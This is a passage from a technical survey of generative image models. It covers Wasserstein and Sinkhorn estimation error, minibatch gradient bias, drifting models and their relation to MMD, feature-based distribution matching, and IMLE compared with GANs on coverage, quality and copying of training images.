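The exponent −1/d rules out accurate estimates for images. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) measured the Wasserstein distance between pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional normal distribution, whose true distance is zero. They chose 20 dimensions because CIFAR-10 and CelebA images may vary in roughly that many directions. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10,000 points, they estimated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points.

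The sliced distance avoids this because, as *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (2019) points out, it only requires estimating distances in one dimension. For data uniform between 0 and 1, the average W₂² between two batches of n points is 1/(3(n + 1)). Deshpande and colleagues measured a similar 1/n decline in the squared sliced distance on image datasets. The decline can be slower when the data form separate clusters. If the data are 0 or 10 with equal probability, for example, the average W₂² between two large batches is about 56/√n. But the rate doesn't get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

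For Sinkhorn, the good rate comes with a large factor unless the smoothing is strong. The bound that Genevay, Chizat and colleagues proved contains a term exponential in 1/ε. *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) removed that term. For data within a region of diameter 1, its bound is proportional to

(1 + ε^(−k)) n^(−1/2),

where k is d/2 rounded down. In 20 dimensions, the factor in brackets is 2 for ε = 1 and ten billion for ε = 0.1. In the second case the bound guarantees little until n approaches 10²⁰. Sinkhorn therefore doesn't provide an accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance from a small batch. It replaces that distance with one that is easier to estimate.

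### Minibatches can have the wrong minimum

A noisy loss is tolerable if its gradient is correct on average, as it is for the unbiased estimate of MMD. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) proved that Wasserstein gradients computed from batches are biased, and used the example of a biased coin to show why.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the model outputs heads with probability θ. The true transport distance between them is |θ − 0.6|. Training on batches of flips minimises the average of |θ − h|, where h is the share of heads in a batch. This average is smallest when θ is the median of h, but the correct θ is the mean of h, which is 0.6. With one flip per batch, the median is 1, so the model learns to output heads every time. With six flips per batch, the median is 2/3.

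The same bias can remove rare modes. If 1% of the data sit at one point and the rest at another, a batch of 68 or fewer examples is more likely than not to contain no rare example, so the model with the lowest average loss drops the rare mode completely. The sliced distance has the same bias here, because two points projected onto a line are still two points. The unbiased estimate of the energy distance avoids this problem.

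Bellemare and colleagues also trained a network to predict the year in which a song was written. Training on the batch Wasserstein loss gave significantly worse predictions than training on the energy distance, even when they scored both by the Wasserstein loss. The bias shrinks as batches grow, and they proved that the gradient converges to the true one in the limit. But for any fixed batch size, the bias stays substantial for some distributions.

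### Moving probability and fading it

Bottou, Arjovsky and colleagues (2017), in *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling*, argue that W₁ has a better shape for gradient descent, despite its poor statistical properties. They prove that, for suitable families of generators, descent on W₁ reaches or approaches the global minimum even though the loss is not convex in the weights. The corresponding guarantees for the energy distance are much weaker.

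A small calculation shows how the two distances differ. Suppose all the probability is at 0 and has to get to 10. It can slide there, passing through every position in between, or it can fade out at 0 while fading in at 10. The table adds up the distances between successive distributions along each path, using the square root of the energy distance so that both columns are true distances:

| Path | W₁ | Root of the energy distance |
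|---|---|---|
| Fade in 10 equal steps | 10 | 4.5 |
| Slide in 10 equal steps | 10 | 14 |
| Slide in 100 equal steps | 10 | 45 |

One distribution can change into another by fading, where probability falls in one place as it rises in another, or by sliding, where the samples move through the space between. Both are shortest paths under W₁. Under the energy distance only fading is, and the measured length of the sliding path grows without limit as it is divided into finer steps. A generator changes its distribution mainly by sliding its samples, so it helps to use a loss under which sliding is a shortest path.

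However, the guarantee applies only to the exact distance. Bottou and colleagues themselves note that small batches give severely biased gradients. With a batch of one, the loss is the distance between a random real image and a random generated image, and the generator minimizes it by always outputting the same central image.

### Why Wasserstein GANs make better images

Transport distances are hard to estimate, but Stanczuk and colleagues argue that Wasserstein GANs work because their critics estimate the distance badly. They trained a critic for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, where the exact distance between the sets was 41.21. After they corrected for the critic's slope, its estimate was about a tenth of the true value. In real training, the critic gets at most about ten steps between generator updates.

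Stanczuk and colleagues found that more accurate estimates of the Wasserstein distance made generated CelebA faces worse. A version of the Wasserstein GAN that closely tracks the distance between batches produced blurry faces, while the usual version produced realistic ones. They then dropped the critic and computed the Sinkhorn divergence exactly for every batch. The faces were blurry and lacked variety for regularization strengths ε from 0.01 to 100.

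Batches of real images show why. Stanczuk and colleagues measured the average Wasserstein distance from a random batch of real faces to each of two artificial batches:

- copies of the average face: 47.91
- the centres of clusters of similar faces: 39.44.

A second batch of real faces was further away than either. A perfect generator would therefore have a higher loss than one that produced only the average face. Among all sets of k points, the centres of the best k clusters provably have the smallest W₁ from the dataset. Each centre looks blurred because it is a kind of average of many faces.

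Sampling error explains much of this, but Stanczuk and colleagues think the pixel distance is the more basic problem. Their evidence is that the blur persisted under heavy smoothing, when sampling error is small. That fits the stripes example, in which a grey image is closer to the original than a shifted copy is. But heavy smoothing also brings the loss close to the energy distance, which is insensitive in high dimensions, so the experiment can't show whether the blur came from that insensitivity or from the pixel distance.

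The title's "because" also goes further than the evidence. The experiments show that a Wasserstein GAN doesn't need an accurate distance, and that accurate batch distances on pixels make a poor loss. They don't show that the critic's error makes the GAN's images good. Stanczuk and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that limiting the critic's slope stabilises training whatever the loss. On a mixture of eight Gaussians, a discriminator with a built-in slope limit improved both a Wasserstein GAN and a standard one.

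### Transport in 2026

Recent methods use transport to decide where each sample should move. *RW-Flow* (2026) trains a one-pass generator for data on curved spaces, such as the surface of a sphere. Each step works as follows:

1. Generate two independent batches of samples and draw a batch of real data.
2. Use Sinkhorn's algorithm to find the direction in which each sample in the first batch should move to reach the data.
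3. Find the direction towards the second generated batch in the same way, and subtract it.
4. Move each sample in the first batch a small distance along the result, freeze its new position, and train the generator to output that position for the same noise.

The subtraction plays the same role as the self-matching term in the Sinkhorn divergence. If the generator matches the data, the two directions cancel on average. Matching a sample to itself would weaken the repulsion, as it does in MMD, and using a second batch avoids this.

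*One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) also builds on gradient flows, in which samples move gradually in the direction that lowers a loss. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a form of transport that can leave some probability unmatched, subject to a penalty. This relaxes the rule that forced the sample at 30 to move, so if the penalty is low enough, a plan could again leave such a sample where it is.

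## Drifting models and matching in pretrained features

Deng and colleagues introduced drifting models in February 2026. These models train a generator much as *RW-Flow* does, but use kernel weights instead of a transport plan to determine where each sample should move. They produce some of the best one-pass ImageNet results without a discriminator, although most of their quality seems to come from the pretrained features used to compare images.

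### One training step

Each step of drifting works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of samples and draw a batch of real examples.
2. For each sample x, compute a weighted average of the real examples, with more weight on those near x.
3. Compute a weighted average of the generated samples in the same way.
4. Subtract the average of the generated samples from the average of the real examples. The result is the drift, V(x).
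5. Freeze the position x + V(x) and train the generator to output it for the same noise.

In symbols, with y a real example and x′ a generated sample,

V(x) = E[k(x, y) y]/E[k(x, y)] − E[k(x, x′) x′]/E[k(x, x′)].

The weights come from the Laplace kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖/τ), where the temperature τ sets how quickly they fall with distance. The real examples pull x towards them and the generated samples push it away.

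Suppose the data are 0 and 10, the generated samples are 1 and 2, and τ = 5. For the sample at 1, the data point at 0 has weight e^(−1/5) = 0.82 and the one at 10 has weight e^(−9/5) = 0.17, so the weighted average of the data is 1.68. The full step is:

| | Sample at 1 | Sample at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the data | 1.68 | 2.31 |
| Weighted average of the samples | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Drift | 0.23 | 0.76 |
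| New position | 1.23 | 2.76 |

If the samples can move freely, they are at about −0.06 and 9.7 after eight steps, so each has found its own data point.

The generator's loss is the squared distance between its output and the frozen position, which equals ‖V(x)‖². Freezing the position matters because a generator that always outputs 5 has zero drift, since both averages are then 5. Gretton, Wenliang and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Wasserstein Gradient Flow Interpretation of Drifting Models* that a generator trained to reduce ‖V(x)‖² directly could lower its loss by collapsing, through this kind of cancellation. Freezing makes the gradient with respect to x equal −2V(x), so training moves each sample in the direction of its drift. If the outputs vary even slightly around 5, the drift pushes them apart.

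### Drifting and MMD

Deng and colleagues point out that MMD is related to a special case of drifting. If we drop the denominators and measure positions relative to x, the drift becomes

E[k(x, y)(y − x)] − E[k(x, x′)(x′ − x)],

which is the direction in which gradient descent on a squared MMD moves a sample. For Laplace weights, the MMD kernel is (1 + r/τ)e^(−r/τ), up to scale, where r is the distance between two points.

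The denominators make the most difference far from the data. *Gradient Flow Drifting* (2026) writes the MMD direction as the gradient of p_k − q_k, where p_k and q_k are the data and model densities smoothed by the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the drift is proportional to the gradient of log p_k − log q_k. Taking the logarithm divides each gradient by its density, so the pull doesn't vanish where the density is tiny. If the only data point is 10 bandwidths from a sample, the MMD pull on the sample is almost zero, while the normalised pull is the full 10 bandwidths.

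The difference of log-density gradients also appears in gradient descent on the reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p). Gretton and colleagues therefore interpret Gaussian drifting as an approximate search for the point where that descent stops. *Gradient Flow Drifting* claims that drifting exactly follows the gradient of the KL divergence between the smoothed densities, but Gretton and colleagues show that the true gradient contains a further round of smoothing. Stéphanovitch and Aamari (2026), in *Convergence rates for generative drifting flows*, prove that Gaussian drifting doesn't follow the gradient of any twice-differentiable loss on distributions, so the standard theory of gradient descent can't establish that Gaussian drifting converges.

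The code behind the ImageNet results uses different weights from the formula. It normalises once over the real and generated points together and once across the batch of samples being moved, then takes the geometric mean of the two. It then multiplies the weights on real points by the total weight on generated points, and vice versa, so that attraction and repulsion balance. Normalising twice instead of once lowered FID from 8.92 to 8.46. Gretton and colleagues liken the procedure to Sinkhorn's algorithm stopped partway through its first round.

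The change weakens the advantage over MMD far from the data. In the code, the drift is the difference between two weighted averages, multiplied by both the total weight on real points and the total weight on generated points. A generated point that is close to other generated points but far from any real ones has almost no weight on real points, so it barely moves unless a later rescaling of the whole batch enlarges its drift.

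### Does zero drift mean the model is right?

If the model matches the data, the two weighted averages are equal and the drift is zero everywhere. In practice, sample quality depends heavily on keeping attraction and repulsion balanced. Multiplying the attraction by 1.5 raised FID from 8.46 to 41.05, and removing the repulsion raised it to 177.

For training to be sound, zero drift should also imply that the model matches the data. This holds for the Gaussian kernel. If the drift is zero everywhere, log p_k and log q_k have the same gradient, so they differ by a constant. Both densities integrate to 1, so the constant is zero and p_k = q_k. Gaussian smoothing shrinks frequency components but doesn't remove any, so it can be undone, and p = q.

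Deng and colleagues left open whether zero drift under the Laplace kernel, their default, always means that the two distributions are equal. Lee and Chun proved that it does for any two distributions in *Identifiability and Stability of Generative Drifting in the Companion-Elliptic Kernel Family* (2026). They smooth both distributions with the kernel (1 + r/τ)e^(−r/τ), show that the smoothed distributions must be proportional if the drift is zero, and then undo the smoothing. The proof also covers the Matérn kernels, a family that includes the Laplace kernel.

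Other kernels can fail. Lee and Chun's counterexample is

(sin x/x)⁴ + (sin(√2 x)/(√2 x))⁴,

which is positive everywhere but erases all frequencies above 4√2, about 5.7. Two distributions that differ only by finer ripples than this have zero drift between them.

These theorems require zero drift at every point, while training measures it only at generated samples. The generator that always outputs 5 has zero drift at 5, its only output. Deng and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the model gives positive density to every point, which a generator with a latent code shorter than its output can't do. Their image generator takes as many noise values as it has outputs, so it could in principle satisfy the assumption.

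A small drift is even weaker evidence. Lee and Chun proved that a small drift within a bounded region doesn't guarantee that the model is close to the data. Suppose 10% of a generator's output matches the data perfectly and the other 90% is extremely far away. Near the data, the distant samples have almost no weight, and dividing by the total weight cancels the effect of the missing 90%, so the drift there is almost zero. The training loss would still be high, however, because the drift is large at the distant samples.

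### Modes that are far apart

The same division makes drifting insensitive to how much probability each mode gets. Suppose 80% of the data are at 0 and 20% at 10, while the generator puts half of its samples at each. To match the data, 30% of the samples should move from 10 to 0, but with τ = 2 the drift is only −0.05 at 0 and −0.20 at 10.

A low temperature can also trap samples. If the data are again 0 and 10 in equal shares and the samples start at 1 and 2, lowering τ from 5 to 2 makes both samples settle near 0, at about −0.05 and 0.19, because the data point at 10 has too little weight to attract either. Deng and colleagues argue that drifting resists mode collapse because any mode the generator has missed will attract samples. Their two-dimensional experiments support this, but the effect depends on the temperature. Gretton and colleagues similarly concluded that the method as implemented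 converges poorly with a Gaussian kernel when the data and the model have distant modes that don't overlap.

The problem is probably milder on ImageNet, even though the highest temperature there is a fifth of the average distance between generated and real features, the same ratio as in the example with τ = 2. Distances in high-dimensional feature spaces tend to be similar, so no single image gets nearly all the weight. The method also computes the drift separately for each class, and the user sets the proportions between classes by choosing the labels.

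### Fine detail and several temperatures

Stéphanovitch and Aamari asked how fast drifting converges under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and a generator that follows the drift exactly. They worked mainly on a space that wraps around at its edges, where any density is a sum of waves. Near a uniform target, an error in the form of a wave with frequency n shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on the kernel. In one dimension, their formulas give:

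| Frequency n | Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | Laplace kernel, τ = 1 | Average over all Gaussian scales up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.00009 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A wide kernel smooths away fine ripples before the drift is computed, so the drift doesn't correct them. For the full nonlinear equation, Stéphanovitch and Aamari proved that the worst-case reverse KL after time t can't fall faster than about (log t)^(−β) with a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth, or about t^(−2β/(d+1)) with a Laplace kernel, where β measures the smoothness of the target and d is the dimension. For β = 1 and d = 20, t must grow about 1,450-fold to halve the Laplace bound.

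Their remedy is to average the drift over a continuous range of scales down to zero, with extra weight on the finest. They proved that this restores exponential convergence for smooth targets close to a uniform or standard normal distribution. A finite set of scales lacks this guarantee because some ripples are too fine for even the smallest scale to capture.

In experiments on a two-dimensional target with one broad and one fine ripple, the gain from using several kernel scales depended heavily on sampling noise. With exact densities, several scales reduced the final KL for the Gaussian kernel from 0.0026 to 5 × 10⁻⁹. With 50,000 examples and random batches, they reduced it only from 0.29 to 0.18, and for the Laplace kernel only from 0.096 to 0.086. They gave essentially no benefit on targets without clearly separate scales. Deng and colleagues already combine three temperatures on ImageNet,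 which gives an FID of 8.46, compared with 8.67 for the best single temperature. This suggests that a fixed scale wasn't the main limit on quality there.

### What produces the ImageNet results

Deng and colleagues started from an MMD generator and added the parts of their method one at a time. Each version used the same data, generator size and number of samples, and trained for 100 epochs:

| Version | FID |
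|---|---|
| MMD on an autoencoder's compressed images | 214.6 |
| The same, on features from a pretrained encoder | 18.61 |
| With drift normalisation and guidance | 10.72 |
| With normalised kernel weights | 8.46 |

The encoder is a convolutional network trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Its weights stay frozen while the generator trains. The method computes a separate drift for features at many resolutions and positions and adds up the losses. Drift normalisation rescales each drift to the same average size. Guidance adds real images from random classes to the points that repel samples, which pushes each output towards what is distinctive about its class.

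The pretrained features give by far the largest improvement. Guidance probably accounts for most of the next largest, since removing it from the full method raises FID from 8.46 to 15.99. Normalising the weights, the change that most clearly separates drifting from MMD, lowers FID by only about 2 points.

Better features also explain much of the drop in FID from 8.46 to the final 1.54. Using a wider encoder, with longer pretraining and some training as a classifier, lowered FID to 3.36. Training the generator for 1,280 epochs with adjusted settings lowered it to 1.75, and using a larger generator lowered it to 1.54. A version that generates pixels directly reached 1.61.

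The final model took about 22 hours of encoder pretraining and 37 hours of generator training on 128 Google TPU v6e chips. In 2026, Falahati and colleagues proposed DriftXpress, which is meant to speed up drifting by projecting the kernel's features.

### Representation distribution matching

Feng and colleagues use the term "representation distribution matching" for any method that trains a one-pass generator by matching the distributions of real and generated features under frozen encoders. Drifting is one such method. Their own version goes back to plain MMD with a Gaussian kernel but estimates it more carefully:

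- The attraction uses all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, which they compress once into a summary based on 4,096 representative points.
- Each update generates 5,120 new samples, so the repulsion is less noisy than with a small batch.
- Ten encoders supply the features, and training gives more weight to those under which the samples are furthest from real images.

To evaluate generators, they compute the sliced Wasserstein distance between generated and training images in the features of 14 encoders. They divide each distance by the one for held-out real images and average the ratios, so real images score 1. Their model scores 1.30, and the one-pass generator they started training from scores 2.05. The drifting model scores 5.93, with ratios from 0.97 to 18.2 across encoders. This is worse than the diffusion model DiT's score of 3.98, even though the drifting model has the better FID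 (1.54 against 2.27).

This measure favours Feng and colleagues' model, because they trained it on ten of the 14 encoders. On the other four, their model scores 1.54, the starting generator 1.98 and the drifting model 4.91. The order is the same as on all 14, but the improvement over the starting generator is smaller.

### Is MMD better than drifting?

Feng and colleagues also compared training losses directly. They fine-tuned copies of one generator for 100 steps on features from a single encoder, DINOv2, and measured the results with two distances. Both gave the same order, from best to worst:

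1. MMD with the 4,096-point summary
2. MMD approximated with random features
3. MMD with exact pairwise comparisons
4. Fréchet distance, as in FID
5. Sliced Wasserstein distance
6. Drifting.

The sliced Wasserstein ratio was 1.49 for exact MMD and 1.75 for drifting. This seems to contradict Deng and colleagues, whose normalised weights outperformed MMD's unnormalised ones.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Deng and colleagues trained from scratch, with 64 real and 64 generated images per class and many features per image. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a generator that was already good, using one feature vector per image. They ran drifting for only about 60 steps so that its running time matched the other runs, and they used a much lower learning rate than the original because the original rate damaged the generator. Their drifting run computed attraction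 from a batch of real images, while the MMD versions used a reference computed from the full training set.

Normalised weights should help most when samples are far from the data, where the MMD gradient almost vanishes. They should help less when fine-tuning a good generator, whose samples start close to the data. Feng and colleagues also suggest that drifting becomes plain MMD as batches grow, but this isn't true of the formula above, because its denominators converge to the smoothed densities, which still vary with location.

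I think the ranking is good evidence for using MMD to fine-tune a strong generator, but weak evidence about training from scratch. Deng and colleagues compared normalised and unnormalised weights when training from scratch with the same data and encoder, and the normalised weights performed better. However, both estimated the attraction from 64 real images per class at each step, so the result might differ with Feng and colleagues' more careful estimate of MMD. In the same ablation, the features mattered far more than the choice between these two losses.

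### What the encoder misses

If an encoder gives the same features to a photograph and its mirror image, a generator could produce only left-facing cats without increasing a loss based on those features. The limited discriminators that Arora and colleagues studied have a similar weakness, but unlike a frozen encoder, a discriminator can learn to detect a fault that the generator develops.

Feng and colleagues showed the problem by training on DINOv2 features alone until the sliced Wasserstein ratio under DINOv2 was 1.01, almost exactly the value for real images. Generated images of some classes, such as lizards, became hard to tell from photographs, but typewriters still had implausible keys. Using many encoders makes such failures less likely, because a fault would have to go undetected by all of them.

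Deng and colleagues add a drifting loss on the generator's raw output, and argue that if this drift is zero, the generator has the right distribution, whatever the encoder misses. This guarantee is weak in practice. They couldn't get drifting to work on ImageNet without an encoder, which they attribute to noisy drift estimates from small batches in high dimensions. Training can also stop while some drifts are nonzero, because the gradients of the losses can cancel.

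An evaluation score can miss the same flaws in images as the encoder used for training. FID uses features from Inception, which was trained to classify ImageNet, and the best drifting encoder was also partly trained on ImageNet labels. Without that training, FID rises only from 1.54 to 1.72, so the labels explain little of the result. Changing the features used for evaluation matters more. On a version of FID based on DINO features, the drifting model scores 143.4 at the setting with the best ordinary FID, which is worse than the 122.3 scored by DMF, another one-pass model. With stronger guidance, the drifting model reaches 96.5.

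The training data can also favour a particular score. Feng and colleagues converted FLUX.2 [klein], a four-step text-to-image model, into a one-pass model in about 90 GPU-hours. The new model scores 0.826 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, compared with 0.794 for the original. But its reference images included outputs of the original model that a detector had confirmed as correct by GenEval's standards, so the higher score partly reflects this selection.

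Drifting doesn't need an encoder for low-dimensional data. For robot control, Deng and colleagues applied it to the raw control data and compared it with a diffusion policy that takes 100 steps. The drifting policy, which takes one pass, succeeded more often in the first phase of a block-pushing task (56% against 36%), but less often in a tool-hanging task with camera images as input (67% against 73%).

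## Measured coverage, quality and copying compared with GANs

If IMLE covers the data better than GANs do, its models should produce more of the variety in the data. If it also works better with finite datasets, that variety shouldn't come from copying training images. In published benchmarks, IMLE scores much better than GANs on variety in several settings. These benchmarks rarely show how much of the difference is due to the training objective, and most of them can't be used to check whether a model covers the data or copies training images.

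An ideal experiment would train the same generator once with IMLE and once against a discriminator, using the same data and the same amount of computation. None of the image benchmarks below does all of this. Yin and Zhou used the same generator throughout, but they tested a method related to IMLE, on a two-dimensional grid of Gaussians.

The remaining differences are large enough to matter. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues changed only the mapper of a GAN, StyleGAN2, on CIFAR-10. Increasing the mapper's depth from two layers to 32 lowered recall from 0.66 to 0.55 and raised precision from 0.73 to 0.77. Training compute differs even more. Their IMLE models took about 56 GPU-days on CIFAR-10, while StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for limited data, took about four. IMLE methods also tend to compare images through pretrained networks. For CIFAR-10 and faces, Vashist and Li use a loss that combines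 pixels with a learned perceptual distance and features from DINO, a large pretrained encoder.

### Conditional images

The conditional IMLE paper comes closest to a controlled comparison. Li and colleagues compared their model with BicycleGAN, a conditional GAN with an extra encoder to keep its outputs varied. They trained BicycleGAN once with its own generator and once with theirs. The task was to enlarge photographs eightfold in both width and height, and they tested the models on 80 unseen photographs, with 50 samples for each.

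Their score, faithfulness-weighted variance, measures how far each sample lies from the average sample for the same input. It multiplies this by exp(−d/(2σ²)), where d is the sample's perceptual distance from the original photograph, and adds up the results. Samples far from the original therefore count for little, especially when σ is small. In thousandths, the scores were:

| σ | BicycleGAN, own generator | BicycleGAN, same generator as IMLE | Conditional IMLE |
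|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43.1 | 30.0 | 59.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.19 | 2.17 | 9.23 |
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.02 |

With the same generator, IMLE scores 2.0, 4.3 and 8.9 times as high as BicycleGAN, but the score mixes variety with accuracy. If both methods' samples varied equally and IMLE's were closer to the original by 0.1, the ratios would be 1.7, 3.5 and 9.2, close to those Li and colleagues measured. In their pictures, BicycleGAN with the shared generator also got the colours of a strawberry and an insect wrong, which supports the accuracy explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that IMLE's samples are more faithful to the input, but weak evidence that they are more varied. Copying can't explain the result, because the test photographs were new.

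To turn scene layouts into street scenes, Li and colleagues used a generator based on CRN, a non-adversarial network. CRN with noise as an extra input had a diversity score of 0.12, compared with 0.19 for conditional IMLE. But the IMLE model scored only 0.10 without its noise encoder, so its lead depends on the architecture as well as the objective. They also tried to train BicycleGAN with their generator, but training was unstable and weeks of tuning produced no reasonable images. Pix2pix-HD, a GAN designed for this task, gave almost the same image whatever the noise.

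CHIMLE has the widest conditional comparison. Peng and colleagues tested it on four tasks against four GANs. The table takes the best of the four GANs on each measure, and gives variance in thousandths with σ = 0.2:

| Task | FID: best GAN | FID: conditional IMLE | FID: CHIMLE | Variance: best GAN | Variance: conditional IMLE | Variance: CHIMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night to day | 179.1 | 166.3 | 141.4 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
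| Enlarging 16 times | 48.0 | 28.4 | 16.0 | 0.84 | 5.22 | 5.61 |
| Colouring | 27.7 | 63.0 | 24.3 | 18.3 | 14.7 | 27.1 |
| Restoring compressed photographs | 87.4 | 101.7 | 73.7 | 1.12 | 3.14 | 3.80 |

CHIMLE scores best in every column, though it also has its own generator. On colouring, shown in the middle columns, the earlier conditional IMLE model scored worse than a GAN called MoNCE on both measures, so dropping the discriminator doesn't guarantee more faithful variety.

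Peng and colleagues also searched for the latent code that brought each trained model's output closest to the real image. For enlarging images, CHIMLE's mean squared error was 0.0015, against 0.0138 for the best GAN. For colouring them, it was 0.0003 against 0.0109. This test shows what a generator can produce but doesn't measure how often it does so. CHIMLE's latent code includes noise at the resolution of the image, so the search can adjust a great many numbers, and some of the codes it finds may be very unlikely in ordinary sampling.

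Ordinary recall scores barely differed between the methods, ranging from 0.95 to 0.97 for CHIMLE and from 0.92 to 0.96 for the best GAN on each task. This score pools the outputs for all inputs, as Peng and colleagues point out, so a GAN that colours each parrot in only one way can still cover the full range of parrots.

### A hundred training images

Aghabozorgi and colleagues argue that on very small datasets GANs ignore some of the training images and overfit to the rest. On nine such datasets, Vashist and colleagues compared RS-IMLE with Adaptive IMLE and four GANs built for small datasets: FastGAN, FakeCLR, FreGAN and ReGAN. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues collected the recall scores, which include only FastGAN among the GANs:

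| Dataset | Images | FID: best of four GANs | FID: Adaptive IMLE | FID: RS-IMLE | Recall: FastGAN | Recall: Adaptive IMLE | Recall: RS-IMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 100 | 29.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Grumpy Cat | 100 | 20.6 | 19.1 | 11.5 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Panda | 100 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Human faces | 100 | 50.5 | 33.2 | 12.9 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
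| Cat | 160 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Dog | 389 | 44.4 | 43.0 | 23.1 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Anime faces | 120 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 35.8 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Skulls | 96 | 106.5 | 81.9 | 51.1 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Shells | 64 | 120.9 | 108.5 | 55.4 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

FastGAN's recall of 0.03 on skulls means that its samples cover about three of the 96 training images. Adaptive IMLE covers ten times as many, although its FID is often only slightly better than the best GAN's.

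Network size doesn't explain the lead. RS-IMLE has 36 million parameters, and the GANs have between 24 and 147 million. Vashist and colleagues also trained a version of RS-IMLE with 12 million parameters and a shorter latent code. Its FIDs were 53.8 on anime faces, 71.7 on shells and 64.3 on skulls, still better than every GAN in the table on each dataset.

Copying is a much more serious alternative explanation. These scores compare samples with the same hundred or so images that the model trained on, so a generator that reproduced them exactly would get almost perfect results. RS-IMLE also rejects candidates that are already close to a training image and pulls the others closer, which, if carried to completion, leaves nearly every sample within the rejection threshold of some training image. Its average precision of 0.97 is therefore roughly what its training would produce if it succeeded,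 whether or not the samples are new. The table is strong evidence that FastGAN leaves out most of its training images and that IMLE doesn't, but it can't show that IMLE learns anything about cats beyond the 160 in the dataset.

### CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ

On larger datasets the contrast with GANs takes a different form, because IMLE leads on precision and recall but trails on FID. The table combines results from Vashist and Li with those from Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, whose model is RS-IMLE with a recursive mapper:

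| Data | Model | Kind | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 1.86 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleFormer | GAN | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM | Diffusion | 1.96 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanFlow, one step | Flow | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | RS-IMLE, recursive mapper | IMLE | 3.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROMS-IMLE | IMLE | 3.93 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
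| CelebA-HQ | StyleSwin | GAN | 7.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| CelebA-HQ | RDM | Diffusion | 5.77 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| CelebA-HQ | RS-IMLE, recursive mapper | IMLE | 10.67 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| CelebA-HQ | ROMS-IMLE | IMLE | 6.70 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

R3GAN, the GAN that found every digit combination on Stacked MNIST, is missing from both papers' comparisons.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues show about 4,000 random samples from their CIFAR-10 model and report that each of the ten classes appears hundreds of times, which rules out the loss of a whole class. They also describe the flow models' low FID and recall below 0.6 as consistent with mode collapse. That reading assumes that a model with full coverage would have much higher recall, which is doubtful.

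### Scores against the training set

For both datasets, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues compute precision and recall against the training images. Vashist and Li don't name their reference set, but their CIFAR-10 figures for MeanFlow and a consistency model match those of Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues to two decimal places, so they probably used the training images too.

A generator that output each training image once would score 1 on both precision and recall. A perfect generator, which sampled new images from the true distribution, would score lower. Suppose the real and generated sets each contain 50,000 independent draws from the same normal distribution, in a very large number of dimensions. On average, a real point lies inside three of the balls around generated points, because each ball reaches to the third-nearest neighbour. But points slightly nearer the centre of the distribution than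 usual lie in many balls, and most points lie in none. The calculated recall is about 0.27, and by symmetry the precision is the same.

Image features vary in far fewer directions, so a perfect generator of photographs would score higher than that. Interpreting the table requires knowing how much higher, which neither paper reports. One hint is that EDM, MeanFlow and several other diffusion and flow models with low FIDs all have a precision between 0.65 and 0.71 and a recall between 0.58 and 0.62. If new photographs would score about the same, a precision of 0.91 means that ROMS-IMLE's samples lie closer to the training images than new photographs do. Scoring CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images as though a model had generated them would show what precision new photographs get, and would take little computation.

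Recall has another weakness that matters particularly for IMLE, whose loss tolerates stray samples. Suppose the real data are 0, 0.1, 10 and 10.1, and the samples are 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 30. For simplicity, let each ball reach only to the nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour of the stray sample at 30 is 0.1, so its ball runs from 0.1 to 59.9 and includes both 10 and 10.1. Recall is therefore 1, although no sample is near 10 or 10.1. A later measure, coverage, is the fraction of balls around real points that contain a sample, which is ½ here. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues report coverage for their GANs (0.93 for StyleGAN2-ADA on CIFAR-10) but not for their IMLE models.

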